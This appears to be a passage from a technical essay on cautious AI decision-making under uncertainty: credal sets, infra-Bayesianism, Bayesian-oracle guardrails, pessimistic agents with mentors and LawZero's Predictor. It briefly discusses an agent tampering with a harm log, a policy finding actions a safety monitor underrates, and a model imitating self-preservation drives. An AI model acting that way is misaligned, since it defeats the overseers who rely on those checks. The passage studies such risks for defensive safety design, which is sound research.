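Suppose the agent holds the bet on black or yellow, and then learns that the ball is not yellow. The bet now wins only if the ball is black, so its lowest expected payoff is $0, because the urn may have no black balls. A bet on red would win with a probability of at least 1/3, since there are at most 60 black balls to 30 red ones. The agent would therefore pay up to $33.33 to swap. But planning to swap whenever the ball is not yellow is the same as betting on red or yellow from the start, and the agent ranked that bet lower even without a fee.

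The other drawback is dilation, in which an observation widens the range of probabilities whatever its result. Suppose a source's scripts are destructive exactly 1% of the time, and a scanner never misjudges a script. Its warning light, however, may be wired backwards, so that it lights up only for safe scripts. The agent knows only that the chance of this is between 10% and 90%. If the light comes on, the probability that the script is destructive is 8.3% when the chance of reversed wiring is 10%, and 0.1% when it is 90%. If the light stays off, the probability is 0.1% in the first case and 8.3% in the second.

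Whichever way the light turns out, the agent's probability goes from exactly 1% to a range of 0.1% to 8.3%. Without looking at the light, the agent would have run the script, at an expected loss of 1. After looking, its worst expected loss is 8.3 for running the script and 3.75 for asking, so it always asks. Before the scan, the expected loss of always asking is 3.09, so the agent would do better to cover the light, which a Bayesian agent never has reason to do.

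An agent can avoid both problems by choosing a complete policy at the start and keeping to it. In the scanner example, always running the script has an expected loss of 1 whatever the chance of reversed wiring, and no other policy guarantees a lower expected loss. But an agent that works for years can't list every possible history in advance, so it needs a way to update that preserves its original plan.

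### Smooth ambiguity

Under a worst-case rule, a prior can determine which action is chosen if it lies just inside the set, but has no effect if it lies just outside. Smooth ambiguity models instead weight each prior and penalise actions whose expected losses vary greatly across priors.

Hansen and Sargent derive one such model by imagining an adversary who may shift the weights towards bad priors but pays a penalty for moving away from the original ones. If the penalty is ξ times the relative entropy, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, an action's score in terms of loss is

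ξ log Σᵢ wᵢ exp(Lᵢ/ξ)

where wᵢ is the weight of prior i and Lᵢ is the action's expected loss under it. A very large ξ makes shifting the weights prohibitively expensive, and the score becomes the ordinary weighted average. As ξ approaches zero, the score approaches the worst expected loss.

Suppose the agent gives p = 0.01 a weight of 0.9 and p = 0.2 a weight of 0.1. The weighted average loss is 2.9 for running the script and 3.26 for asking, so a Bayesian runs it. With ξ = 10, the scores are 5.5 for running and 3.3 for asking, so the agent asks. It switches from running to asking when ξ falls below about 50.

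The formula also shows how far the adversary shifts the weights. With ξ = 10, the weight on p = 0.2 rises from 10% to 43% when the agent considers running, but only to 12% when it considers asking, which is less sensitive to p. Hansen and Sargent recommend inspecting the worst-case prior from such a calculation. They add that it is not a belief, because it depends on the losses as well as the evidence.

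A designer using this model still has to supply the weights and choose ξ. The model also does not eliminate dynamic inconsistency. Suppose an agent gives equal weight to an urn with no black balls and one with 60, and updates those weights by Bayes' theorem. For every finite ξ, the agent prefers the bet on black or yellow before the draw but switches to red after learning that the ball is not yellow.

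### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning with credal sets, mainly for agents that cannot describe their environment completely. Kosoy told Daniel Filan on the AXRP podcast that the theory builds on existing work on imprecise probability and applies it to reinforcement learning.

In this theory, the agent's candidate models can be partial. For example, every even-numbered bit in an endless sequence might be 0, while the others follow no pattern that the agent could compute. A Bayesian agent has to assign probabilities to all the bits, but an infra-Bayesian agent can use the set of all distributions under which the even-numbered bits are 0, without committing to probabilities for the others. Similarly, the database agent could have a partial model in which the contractor's scripts never touch the backups, without assigning probabilities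 to what else they do.

The agent can hold many partial models and put an ordinary prior over them. It takes the worst case within each model and averages the results using the prior. Suppose the contractor is either careful, with p between 0 and 0.01, or careless, with p between 0.02 and 0.1, and the agent gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Running the script scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 and asking scores 3.17. Lower scores are better, so the agent runs the script. If the agent has no grounds for the weights, it merges the two ranges and takes a single worst case. Running then scores 10 and asking scores 3.9, so it asks.

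To avoid dynamic inconsistency, Kosoy and Appel replaced the distributions in the set with affine measures. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small working version. In their agent, an affine measure consists of a probability distribution μ, a scale factor λ and an added constant c. It gives a payoff function f the value

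λ E_μ[f] + c

where E_μ is the average under μ. The agent starts with λ = 1 and c = 0, so that each affine measure is an ordinary distribution. The lower expectation of f is the smallest of these values over the whole set, and the agent picks the policy whose lower expectation is highest.

When an observation arrives, the agent keeps the part of λμ that is consistent with it, without scaling that part to a total of 1. It then adds to c the payoff its policy would have earned in the branches the observation ruled out, weighted by their probability. Finally, it rescales every member of the set in the same way, so that a guaranteed payoff of 0 has a value of 0 and a guaranteed payoff of 1 has a value of 1.

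In the urn example, let k be the number of black balls. The agent holds the bet on black or yellow and learns that the ball is not yellow. For each k, the constant becomes 100 × (60 − k)/90, which is what the bet would have earned on yellow. Keeping the bet on black has a value of

100 × k/90 + 100 × (60 − k)/90 = 66.67

for every k. Swapping to red has a value of 33.33 + 100 × (60 − k)/90, which falls to 33.33 when k = 60. The agent keeps the bet on black, as it had planned. The urn with no black balls no longer counts against that bet, because it is also the urn in which the bet would have done best on yellow. The same update leads the agent with the badly wired scanner to ignore the light and run the script.

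With a single distribution in the set, the constant is the same for every option and the update reduces to Bayes' theorem. Aryal and colleagues confirmed this in four simple tests, in which their agent and a Bayesian one behaved identically. They also found that the agent can keep the calculation small by storing only the corners of the set, as a short list of affine measures. This is enough because only the corners can determine the worst case, and the update never creates new ones.

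A drawback of the method is that the agent must remember what its policy would have earned in situations that can no longer occur. For an agent with a set of priors, the payments on a yellow ball still matter after it learns that the ball is not yellow, because they determine which urn is the worst case. If the agent forgets them, it will act against its own plan. An agent with a single prior can ignore those payments once it knows the ball is not yellow.

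### Betting against a predictor

In *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, Gelb (2025) uses a thought experiment to argue that Bayesian agents need this kind of caution. A questioner called Omega chooses one of two yes-or-no questions to ask, and the answer to each is "yes" with probability 1/2. Bob, a Bayesian, can bet on "yes", bet on "no" or refuse. He wins $1.10 if he is right and loses $1 if he is wrong. The bet appears to be worth 0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 1 = $0.05, so he accepts.

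But Omega knows a great deal about the answers and can predict how Bob would bet on each question. Bob's bets are right on both questions with a probability of only 1/4. In every other case, Omega can ask one that he will get wrong. His expected payoff is therefore

0.25 × 1.10 − 0.75 × 1 = −$0.475

Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, assigns no probabilities to how Omega chooses its question. Her credal set includes distributions under which Omega asks a question she will get wrong, if such a question exists. Every bet therefore has a negative lower expectation, while refusing is worth 0, so she refuses.

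Gelb calls this a Dutch book, but Bob can win a single round, and his loss becomes nearly certain only over many rounds. The argument also depends on what Bob believes about Omega. Gelb assumes that Bob's answer does not affect the truth. Bob can accept this and still allow that Omega's choice of question depends on the answer he is going to give. If he knows how Omega works, he calculates the same −$0.475 and refuses.

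If Bob only suspects that Omega picks questions against him, he can learn from his results. Suppose he gives that hypothesis a probability of 1% and gives 99% to the hypothesis that Omega picks at random. Each wrong answer multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis by 1.5, and each right answer halves them. Bob stops betting when the probability of the first hypothesis passes about 9.5%. If Omega is working against him, this takes roughly twenty rounds on average, and his expected loss by then is about $9. Ingrid loses nothing, but if Omega picks at random, she gives up five cents a round for as long as she refuses to bet.

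So the thought experiment counts against Bayesian agents whose hypothesis class doesn't include Omega, but not against Bayesian decision theory as such. Many learning agents are of this kind, because in the standard models of reinforcement learning the environment can respond to the agent's past actions but not to its policy. A designer can add a hypothesis about a predictor, but it has to be specific enough to give probabilities for what the predictor will do, whereas Ingrid's set only has to leave open the possibility of a predictor.

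### What the regret bounds guarantee

Refusing every bet is safe but teaches Ingrid nothing about Omega. The square-root bounds that Appel and Kosoy proved are for an agent that does learn from its results. Each model M assigns every action a set of distributions over results, and nature may pick any distribution in that set, round after round, with full knowledge of the past. Let v(M) be the highest expected reward per round that the agent could guarantee if it knew that M was true. Its regret after T rounds is

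T × v(M) − the expected total reward it receives

in the worst environment that M allows.

The agent forecasts the results of its actions with a simulated betting market. Each model has a bettor, who makes money if the model is true and the market's forecasts are far from the model's set. Another bettor makes money whenever the forecasts overstate the reward. The algorithm sets the forecasts so that the bettors' total wealth stays constant whatever happens. Since no bettor can then profit indefinitely, the total forecasting error stays small, and for a finite class of models it grows only with the logarithm of their number. The agent chooses its actions to keep regret low under the models that remain close to the forecast.

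For robust Markov decision processes with episodes of H steps, S states and A actions, Appel and Kosoy prove that regret after T episodes grows no faster than H√(S³AT), ignoring logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew with T^(2/3). Over a million episodes, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000. The result assumes that the agent knows how to calculate its reward from what it observes, and that every episode starts afresh, so damage from one does not carry over into the next. At least one model must also be true, which is easier to satisfy when a model can be a broad set.

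The guarantee is useful to a designer only if the class includes a model that is both true and narrow. If the database agent's only model allows any p from 0 to 1, the best guaranteed loss is 10 per script, and an agent that always declines has no regret, even if 99% of the scripts are safe. If the class also contains the model that p is at most 0.02, and this model is true, the best guaranteed loss falls to 2 per script and the agent has to approach it in the long run.

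Appel and Kosoy measure regret against this guarantee instead of the more usual benchmark, the best policy in hindsight, because regret against that policy must grow exponentially with the length of an episode in some robust Markov decision processes.

### The trap-bandit experiment

Aryal and colleagues ran the first experiments with a working infra-Bayesian learner, including one on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor anticipates the agent's choice. Another experiment used two slot-machine arms whose chances of paying out could change at every step, within 0.3 to 0.7 for the first arm and 0.4 to 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled the second arm, which guaranteed an average reward of at least 0.4. It had lower worst-case regret than Bayesian agents certain of one extreme combination of chances. But Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform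 prior would also have pulled the second arm.

Their trap-bandit experiment is more informative because the agents have something to learn. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the arm that gives this reward more often also has a small chance of a catastrophe, with a reward of −1,000. The reported regrets are consistent with runs of 100 pulls and a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trapped arm.

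The Bayesian agents had a prior probability that the world was risky. One kind always took the action with the highest expected reward, and the other used Thompson sampling. The infra-Bayesian agent had the same prior over which arm was which, but it did not assign a probability to whether the world was risky and instead planned for the worse of the two cases. Regret has its usual meaning here, not the one Appel and Kosoy use.

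| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior for risky | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 99% | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 1% | 0.650 | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 0.075 | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.645 | 595.2 | 950.4 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0.000 | 39.6 | 40 |
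| 1% | Bayesian | 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.015 | 1.6 | 6.8 |

When nearly all worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent did exactly as well as the Bayesian agent with the right prior. The Bayesian agent with a prior of 1% did far worse, because it kept pulling the trapped arm. It had no warning, since a trapped arm looks just like a good one until the first catastrophe.

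In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, which corresponds to pulling the worse arm 99 times out of 100. The Bayesian agent's median regret was 0.4. These medians leave out the rare worlds with a trap, but including them raises the Bayesian agent's average regret to only about 7.

The comparison depends heavily on the wrong prior that Aryal and colleagues chose. If the chance of a risky world is α, the arm that gives rewards more often has an average reward of 0.7 − 10α, which is better than the other arm's 0.3 only when α is below 4%. A Bayesian agent with a prior of 50% would therefore have avoided the trap just as the infra-Bayesian agent did, and given up just as much reward in safe worlds. The experiment shows that a worst-case rule protects an agent from a confident but wrong prior, but not that it has an advantage over a Bayesian agent whose prior reflects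 ignorance.

The experiment also does not isolate the value of the infra-Bayesian update, because it included no agent that held a credal set and updated each distribution separately. The infra-Bayesian agent avoided the trap only because its designers had listed trapped worlds among the possibilities. Aryal and colleagues describe the system as a proof of concept. It handles only problems with finitely many outcomes, few hypotheses and no changing state, and its regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

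A designer choosing between the two agents for a task like this has to judge whether the chance of a trap is above or below 4%. The designer cannot make that judgment from a credal set that merely contains both safe and risky worlds.

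## Acting cautiously on a posterior

A prior supplies the weights that a credal set lacks, but a plausible hypothesis that predicts a disaster may still have little effect on an average over all the hypotheses. Some AI safety researchers therefore keep a single prior, update it by Bayes' theorem, and then guard against the worst hypothesis that remains plausible.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024; later published at the 2025 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence) explains the idea with a committee of wise people. Each member has a theory that fits the evidence, and one theory is correct, but nobody knows which. If the members vote on whether an action is dangerous, they may outvote the one who is right. They can avoid this by acting on the highest danger predicted by any member whose theory is still plausible.

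### A shortlist of plausible hypotheses

Bengio and colleagues propose a guardrail, a program that checks each action an agent proposes and blocks it if the estimated probability of harm is above a threshold. Harm can be any yes-or-no event, such as the loss of customer records. The guardrail ranks the hypotheses from most to least probable and puts the nth hypothesis on a shortlist if

P(hₙ | data) ≥ α × [P(h₁ | data) + … + P(hₙ | data)]

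where α is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. The estimate is the highest probability of harm under any hypothesis on the shortlist.

Suppose the database agent has four hypotheses about how a contractor prepared a script, each with its own probability that the script will delete records:

| Hypothesis | Posterior | Running total | Posterior as a share of running total | Probability of harm |
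|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested on this database | 0.60 | 0.60 | 100% | 0.001 |
| Tested on a similar database | 0.30 | 0.90 | 33% | 0.02 |
| Never tested | 0.08 | 0.98 | 8.2% | 0.5 |
| Written for another system | 0.02 | 1.00 | 2% | 0.9 |

The posterior predictive probability of harm is 0.065. With α = 0.1, only the top two hypotheses are on the shortlist. Lowering α to 0.05 adds the third, and lowering it to 0.01 adds the fourth. If the agent uses each estimate as its value of p in the original loss table, it chooses as follows:

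| Rule | Estimated probability of harm | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior average | 0.065 | Ask |
| Shortlist, α = 0.1 | 0.02 | Run |
| Shortlist, α = 0.05 | 0.5 | Ask |
| Shortlist, α = 0.01 | 0.9 | Decline |

With a large α, the shortlist is less cautious than averaging, because it drops the improbable hypotheses that account for most of the risk. A designer who adopts this rule for safety has to choose α carefully.

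The shortlist is finite even if the agent has infinitely many hypotheses. Each new member raises the running total of posterior probability by a factor of at least 1/(1 − α), and the total cannot exceed 1. With α = 0.05 and a top posterior of 0.6, the shortlist contains at most ten hypotheses.

### Why the truth usually stays on the shortlist

The estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm whenever the true hypothesis is on the shortlist. Misleading evidence can lower the posterior of the true hypothesis, but rarely by much.

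The earlier scanner example shows why. Suppose a script is in fact destructive and the agent starts with p = 0.01, so 1/p is 100. With probability 0.9 the scanner raises an alarm, p rises to 1/12, and 1/p falls to 12. With probability 0.1 there is no alarm, p falls to about 0.0011, and 1/p rises to 892. The expected value of 1/p after the scan is 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 892 = 100, the same as before the scan.

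The same holds for any observation. If h* is the true hypothesis, Bayes' theorem makes the new reciprocal P(x) / [P(x | h*) P(h*)] after observation x. Averaging over the observations that h* produces gives

Σₓ P(x | h*) × P(x) / [P(x | h*) P(h*)] = Σₓ P(x) / P(h*) = 1 / P(h*)

or less, if some observations are impossible under h*. The reciprocal is therefore a positive quantity that never rises on average. By a theorem known as Ville's inequality, the probability that such a quantity ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true hypothesis never falls below δ times its prior, however long the agent runs. In the scanner example, the posterior falls to 11.2% of the prior with probability 10%, so the limit of 11.2% is nearly exact.

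Any hypothesis with a posterior of at least α is on the shortlist, because the running total is never more than 1. If α is less than δ P(h*), it follows that with probability at least 1 − δ,

P(harm | h*, data, action) ≤ the highest P(harm | h, data, action) for any h on the shortlist

at every step and for every action the guardrail considers. The observations can depend on one another and on what the agent has done, but h* must have had a positive prior probability.

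Suppose the four hypotheses in the example have equal priors of 1/4. With α = 0.01, the guarantee holds at any confidence level below 96%. With α = 0.05 it holds only below 80%, and with α = 0.1 only below 60%.

A posterior average gives a much weaker guarantee. The average is at least the true hypothesis's posterior times its probability of harm, so the true probability of harm is at most the average divided by δ P(h*). For 95% confidence in the example, this limit is 0.065 / (0.05 × 0.25), or about 5.2, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. Bengio and colleagues prove a tighter version that replaces the average with its largest term, but this lowers the limit only to 3.2.

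They also prove a result for independent samples from a fixed distribution. The posterior then converges on the truth, and the guardrail can take its estimate from the hypothesis with the largest product of posterior and probability of harm. In the example, this hypothesis is "never tested", with a product of 0.04, so the estimate is 0.5. With enough data, this estimate is never below the true probability of harm. But the theorem doesn't give the amount of data required, and an agent that learns from its own actions doesn't receive independent samples.

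To set α for the general guarantee, the designer needs a lower bound on the prior probability of the true hypothesis, which nobody knows in advance. With a million equally probable hypotheses and 95% confidence, α must be below 5 × 10⁻⁸. Any hypothesis with a posterior of one in twenty million then makes the shortlist, and for almost any action, one of these hypotheses may well predict harm.

### The exploding bandit

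Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a ten-armed slot machine that can explode. Each arm has up to ten features, and a hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features pay. An arm's average reward is the number of paying features it has, and each pull adds noise with a standard deviation of 1. The agent can see the features but not the list. It starts with equal probabilities for all 1,024 possible lists and updates them based on its rewards.

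The agent favours arms with high expected rewards, but the machine explodes if any single reward exceeds a limit. The researchers set this limit at the typical average reward of the best arm, so the arms the agent favours most are often the most dangerous. An episode lasts up to 25 pulls and ends early if the machine explodes, which counts as a death. Before each pull, the guardrail blocks every arm whose estimated probability of an explosion is above a threshold C. If it blocks all ten arms, the episode ends.

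The researchers compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes. One calculated the true probability of an explosion from the hidden list. The other three had no access to that list and used the posterior average, the shortlist and the largest product, respectively.

| Guardrail | Deaths and rewards |
|---|---|
| True probability | Almost no deaths at low thresholds, but many at C = 0.1 |
| Posterior average | No deaths at low thresholds, frequent deaths at higher ones; generally less reward than with the true probability |
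| Shortlist, α near 0 | Few deaths and little reward, because it blocked almost every arm |
| Shortlist, middling α | Similar to the posterior average, sometimes better and sometimes worse |
| Shortlist, α near 1 | Frequent deaths; more reward up to a point, until early deaths cut too many episodes short |
| Largest product | About as cautious as the shortlist with a low α |

At C = 0.1, agents died even when they knew each arm's risk exactly, because small risks add up over repeated pulls. An agent that takes a 10% risk on each of 25 pulls has a 93% chance of dying. Keeping the total risk below 10% would require a threshold of about 0.4% per pull.

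The theoretical guarantee is also weak at this scale. With 1,024 equally probable lists, 95% confidence requires an α below 0.00005, and there is no guarantee for an α above 1/1,024. In a separate test where the agent pulled arms at random, shortlists with larger values of α overestimated the risk much more often than the theory required. But most of these overestimates were for less dangerous arms. For arms with a true explosion probability of 0.5, the shortlist with a large α usually underestimated the risk.

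The results give little reason to prefer the shortlist to the posterior average in this task. However, the task suits averaging unusually well, because the researchers drew each hidden list from the same uniform distribution that the agent used as its prior, so the agent's average probabilities were correct over many episodes. A shortlist would help more if the agent's prior gave the true list too little weight, which the experiment did not test.

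### When the record of harm is wrong

An explosion is easy to observe, but a company may learn about lost records only from a log, which an agent could tamper with. Bengio and colleagues consider two hypotheses that differ only in whether harm means that records are lost or that the log reports a loss. While the log works, both hypotheses make the same predictions, so no amount of data changes their relative probabilities.

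If α is small enough, both hypotheses are likely to stay on the shortlist until the log first fails. If the hypothesis about lost records also treats tampering as harmful, the guardrail can block the agent's first attempt to alter the log. It has to block that first attempt, because once the log is wrong, its data favour the hypothesis that harm is whatever the log reports.

This example assumes that a computer can hold both hypotheses and calculate their posteriors, which is feasible for 1,024 lists of zeros and ones but not for detailed models of a company's systems. Bengio and colleagues' open problems include estimating the posterior efficiently and finding the worst plausible hypothesis each time an agent proposes an action. A full hypothesis about the world may also be too large to work with, so they suggest looking for guarantees that need only partial explanations, like the stories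 people tell about what could go wrong. Other problems are how to turn an ordinary-language description of harm into an event with a probability, and how to limit false alarms.

They suggest training neural networks to approximate the necessary probabilities, but an agent might learn to find actions whose danger the network underestimates. Matt MacDermott, a co-author, accepts that obtaining such a Bayesian oracle is probably the hard part. He describes the goal as a safety case that includes proofs, which is more modest than a formal proof that a system is safe.

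### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Letting an agent learn from someone who already acts safely can limit excessive caution. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that chooses its own actions by a worst-case rule but sometimes hands control to a mentor, which could be a human or an existing policy that people trust.

The agent takes hypotheses from the top of its ranked list until their combined posterior exceeds a fraction β. It then finds the policy with the highest expected reward under the worst of those hypotheses. In the script example, β = 0.8 covers the top two hypotheses, β = 0.95 covers three and β = 0.99 covers all four. A higher β therefore makes this agent more cautious, whereas a guardrail becomes more cautious with a lower α.

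A pessimistic agent left to itself might never try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter's agent sometimes defers to the mentor. At each step, it draws one hypothesis about the world and one about the mentor's behavior from its posteriors, as in Thompson sampling, and calculates how much reward the mentor would get if both were true. It defers if this exceeds the worst-case value of its own policy by more than a random margin. For example, if the mentor's value is 0.9, the agent's worst-case value is 0.3, and the margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, the agent defers with probability 0.3. It also defers whenever its own worst-case value is zero.

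Each time the agent defers, it can learn about the results of the mentor's actions. It still defers occasionally as long as the mentor seems likely to do much better. Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent performs at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of deferring falls towards zero.

Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. Under an assumption about which hypotheses the agent holds, a designer can choose β so that, with probability as close to 1 as desired, the agent never causes a given event unless the mentor has already caused it. The designer doesn't need to be able to describe the event to the agent.

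Suppose, for example, that the agent's hypotheses include the true one and a copy of it in which all rewards stop once anyone deletes the backups. The two make identical predictions while the backups exist, so the evidence cannot rule out the copy. If the copy's prior is a thousandth of the true hypothesis's prior, and the true hypothesis has a posterior of 0.9, then the copy has a posterior of 0.0009. An agent with β of at least 0.9991 always takes the copy into account, so it has a strong reason to leave the backups alone.

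The agent has the same reason to avoid beneficial events that have never happened, since a hypothesis that otherwise matches the true one can predict disaster after those too. It can do new things safely only if the mentor does them first. The theorem also does not protect against the mentor's mistakes. Cohen and Hutter do not rely on the mentor to spot danger, though, because someone who would never accidentally cause a complicated failure might not recognise the steps that lead to one.

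Cohen and Hutter object that robust Markov decision processes require approximate knowledge of every transition probability, which an agent could gain only by observing the failures it is supposed to avoid. Their own agent can start without that knowledge, but its hypotheses must include both the true environment and the mentor's true policy. The agent's calculations are also intractable in general, so the theorems describe an ideal agent that practical systems would have to approximate.

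### A predictor with no stake in its answers

The research organisation LawZero is working on Scientist AI, a system that would supply approximate posteriors over statements in ordinary language. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes its central component, the Predictor, which answers questions with probabilities and takes no actions of its own. Separate code, which people can inspect, determines how the answers are used.

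The researchers worry that the usual ways of training language models can produce unintended goals. A model that learns to imitate human writing may also imitate human drives such as self-preservation. Further training that rewards the model for answers people like gives it an incentive to influence them. The design tries to remove both sources of hidden goals.

To discourage imitation, the developers would first label the training data. They would record measurements and proven theorems as facts, but most text only as a claim that somebody made. For example, if a contractor writes "this script is safe", the dataset records that the contractor wrote this on a certain date. The Predictor must also assign a probability to the script being safe, as a possible explanation of why the contractor wrote it. A user can then ask whether the script is safe and get an estimate of that probability, instead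 of a prediction of what a contractor would say.

A second trained component, the Explainer, proposes further statements that might account for the evidence, such as "the contractor tested the script". The Predictor assigns probabilities to these statements, and the system can average over several sets of statements to improve its answer. People can check the statements because they are in ordinary language.

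Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect that the Predictor will learn to treat facts and claims differently. A single fact can explain many claims by different people, so a model that includes the fact accounts for the data more compactly. They acknowledge that this needs testing in an actual system. They do not report training a Predictor, and they give requirements for labelling the data but not a complete method.

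### Training that ignores consequences

The developers would train the Predictor on a fixed dataset to avoid rewarding it for influencing events. Its training loss measures only how far its answers are from the Bayesian posterior for that dataset. Nothing that happens after the Predictor gives an answer can affect the current round of training, including the choice of which version to keep. The developers can add later events to the dataset for a new round, but only as further observations to explain.

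The Predictor can still predict the effects of its own answers, including when a forecast changes the outcome it describes. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if the published forecast is 5%, but a 90% chance if the forecast is 90%, because the higher forecast leads customers to withdraw their money. Either forecast would be accurate if published. Under the LawZero design, the separate code chooses between them by a stated rule, such as preferring the forecast that leads to less harm, so the Predictor plays no part in choosing the outcome.

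The researchers also give a mathematical condition for training that ignores consequences. If two futures are equally probable under the prior and share the same past, swapping them must not affect how training treats a Predictor. In one example, a point moves left or right along a line, and the Predictor's forecasts influence its direction. A Predictor that satisfies the same condition can't steer the point towards +5 from both sides, because any pull towards +5 comes with an equal pull towards −5. It could still steer the point towards 0, which is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries the real problem has, which Bengio and colleagues do not analyse.

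### The case that the Predictor is safe

A guardrail uses the Predictor to check the Predictor's own answers. It withholds an answer if releasing it, compared with withholding it, would raise the log-odds of a specified harm, log[p/(1 − p)], by at least a set amount. Going from 1% to 2% raises the log-odds by 0.70, and going from one in a million to two in a million raises them by 0.69. For rare harms, the rule therefore limits the factor by which an answer multiplies the probability of harm, rather than the amount it adds.

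This guardrail uses the Predictor's average over hypotheses. For the script with four hypotheses, a perfect Predictor would give a harm probability of 0.065, whereas the shortlist from the 2024 paper could give 0.5 or 0.9. The LawZero design allows a cautious threshold, but it does not single out the worst plausible hypothesis.

The safety argument concerns the risk that training produces a Predictor with systematic errors that let harmful answers through. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than an acceptable amount, as judged by the exact posterior. Their theorem is

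probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any training loss before training begins, when the Predictors are random. C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share among Predictors with similar losses. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

The theorem follows almost directly from these definitions, so the argument depends on whether C and R are small. The researchers expect R to be small because serious harm usually requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a mental-health chatbot harms 100 users only if its guardrail misjudges 100 critical messages to each of them. If each error had a probability of 1% and the errors were independent, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

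But errors in a single neural network are unlikely to be independent. A Predictor that underrates one kind of warning sign could repeat that mistake with every user. If the 10,000 errors always occurred together, their probability would be 1%. Bengio and colleagues stress that the theorem does not assume independence, and acknowledge that their case for a small R weakens if harmful errors have little effect on the training loss.

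They expect C to be small because training never rewards a Predictor for causing harm. Training could still favour dangerous Predictors by accident, if they shared some feature that helps to reduce the loss. In practice, researchers cannot calculate C or R directly. They could disprove a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous Predictors with similar losses, but failing to find them would not prove the claim. Sampling is especially difficult at the low losses that matter most, because a random network almost never performs as well as a trained one.

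The researchers offer a simpler argument for readers who doubt that C is small. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the exact posterior, and the system becomes as safe as one that uses the exact posterior. This argument doesn't cover the versions that training produces along the way. Neither argument shows that the exact posterior would be safe enough behind the guardrail. Many answers that are acceptable one at a time could add up to a serious risk. If each of 1,000 answers raised the log-odds of harm by 0.01, the total increase could be 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000.

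Bengio and colleagues do not claim to cover deliberate misuse, attacks on the Predictor through its inputs, or agents that others build around it. They also exclude mistakes that result from too little data. If nothing in the dataset suggests that a certain kind of script can delete backups, even an exact posterior may give a low probability of harm, in which case the guardrail will let the script run.

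## When no hypothesis the agent holds is true

The guarantees for the shortlist and for the agent with a mentor require the true hypothesis to have a positive prior probability. Worst-case methods have a similar requirement, since a minimax agent guards only against the hypotheses on its list. But an agent that deals with people, complex software and other agents may be unable to include the true hypothesis on its list. Bayesians and their critics mostly agree on what happens to a posterior in that case, but disagree about whether to repair the list or give up on complete hypotheses.

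### When the class contains the truth

Suppose the true hypothesis h* has a positive prior. The agent's probability for a whole sequence of observations x is an average over its hypotheses, so it can't be lower than the contribution from h* alone:

P(x) ≥ P(h*) P(x | h*)

Log-loss, −log₂ P(x), measures the quality of a prediction. An event to which the agent gave a probability of 1/2 adds one bit. Taking logarithms of the inequality shows that the agent's total log-loss exceeds that of an observer who knew h* from the start by at most log₂(1/P(h*)). If the agent gave h* a prior of 0.01, the excess is at most about 6.6 bits over the agent's whole life. The agent can therefore make only a limited number of serious prediction mistakes before it does almost as well as the observer.

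David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a more general theorem in 1962, known as the merging of opinions. Smorodinsky's *Compatible Measures and Merging* describes two probability distributions that someone updates as information arrives. Suppose the first is true, and every event with positive probability under it also has positive probability under the second. Their predictions of future events will almost surely become close. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* applies this to two agents with different priors who see the same data. For example, two companies that disagree about a contractor will come to agree as they see the same data, if neither rules out what the other considers possible.

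The theorem concerns only the observations the agent actually receives. An agent that declines every script can predict its future observations perfectly and still be wrong about what the scripts would have done.

### The closest hypothesis may lead to the wrong action

In a misspecified class, the posterior still changes with the evidence, but it can't settle on the truth. Let P* be the true distribution of a single observation. The relative entropy from the truth to a hypothesis h is

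D(h) = Σₓ P*(x) log [P*(x) / P(x | h)]

The relative entropy D(h) is zero if h predicts perfectly and grows as the predictions get worse. If observations are independent, each one changes the log-odds of h₁ against h₂ by D(h₂) − D(h₁) on average, so the hypothesis with the smaller relative entropy eventually gets nearly all the probability.

Suppose 5% of a contractor's scripts are destructive, but the agent considers only two possible rates, 1% and 20%, and gives them equal priors.

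| Hypothesis | Relative entropy from the truth | Action it favours | True expected loss of that action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% destructive | 0.041 | Run | 5 |
| 20% destructive | 0.094 | Ask | 3.45 |

After 100 scripts, five of them destructive, the odds are about 190 to 1 in favour of the 1% hypothesis. The agent therefore runs the contractor's scripts, although asking has a lower expected loss. In the long run, it does the same for any true rate between 3.3% and 6.6%. Relative entropy measures how well a hypothesis predicts and does not include the loss of 100 from running a destructive script. A shortlist with α = 0.01 wouldn't help either, because it would exclude the 20% hypothesis, whose posterior is now only 0.5%.

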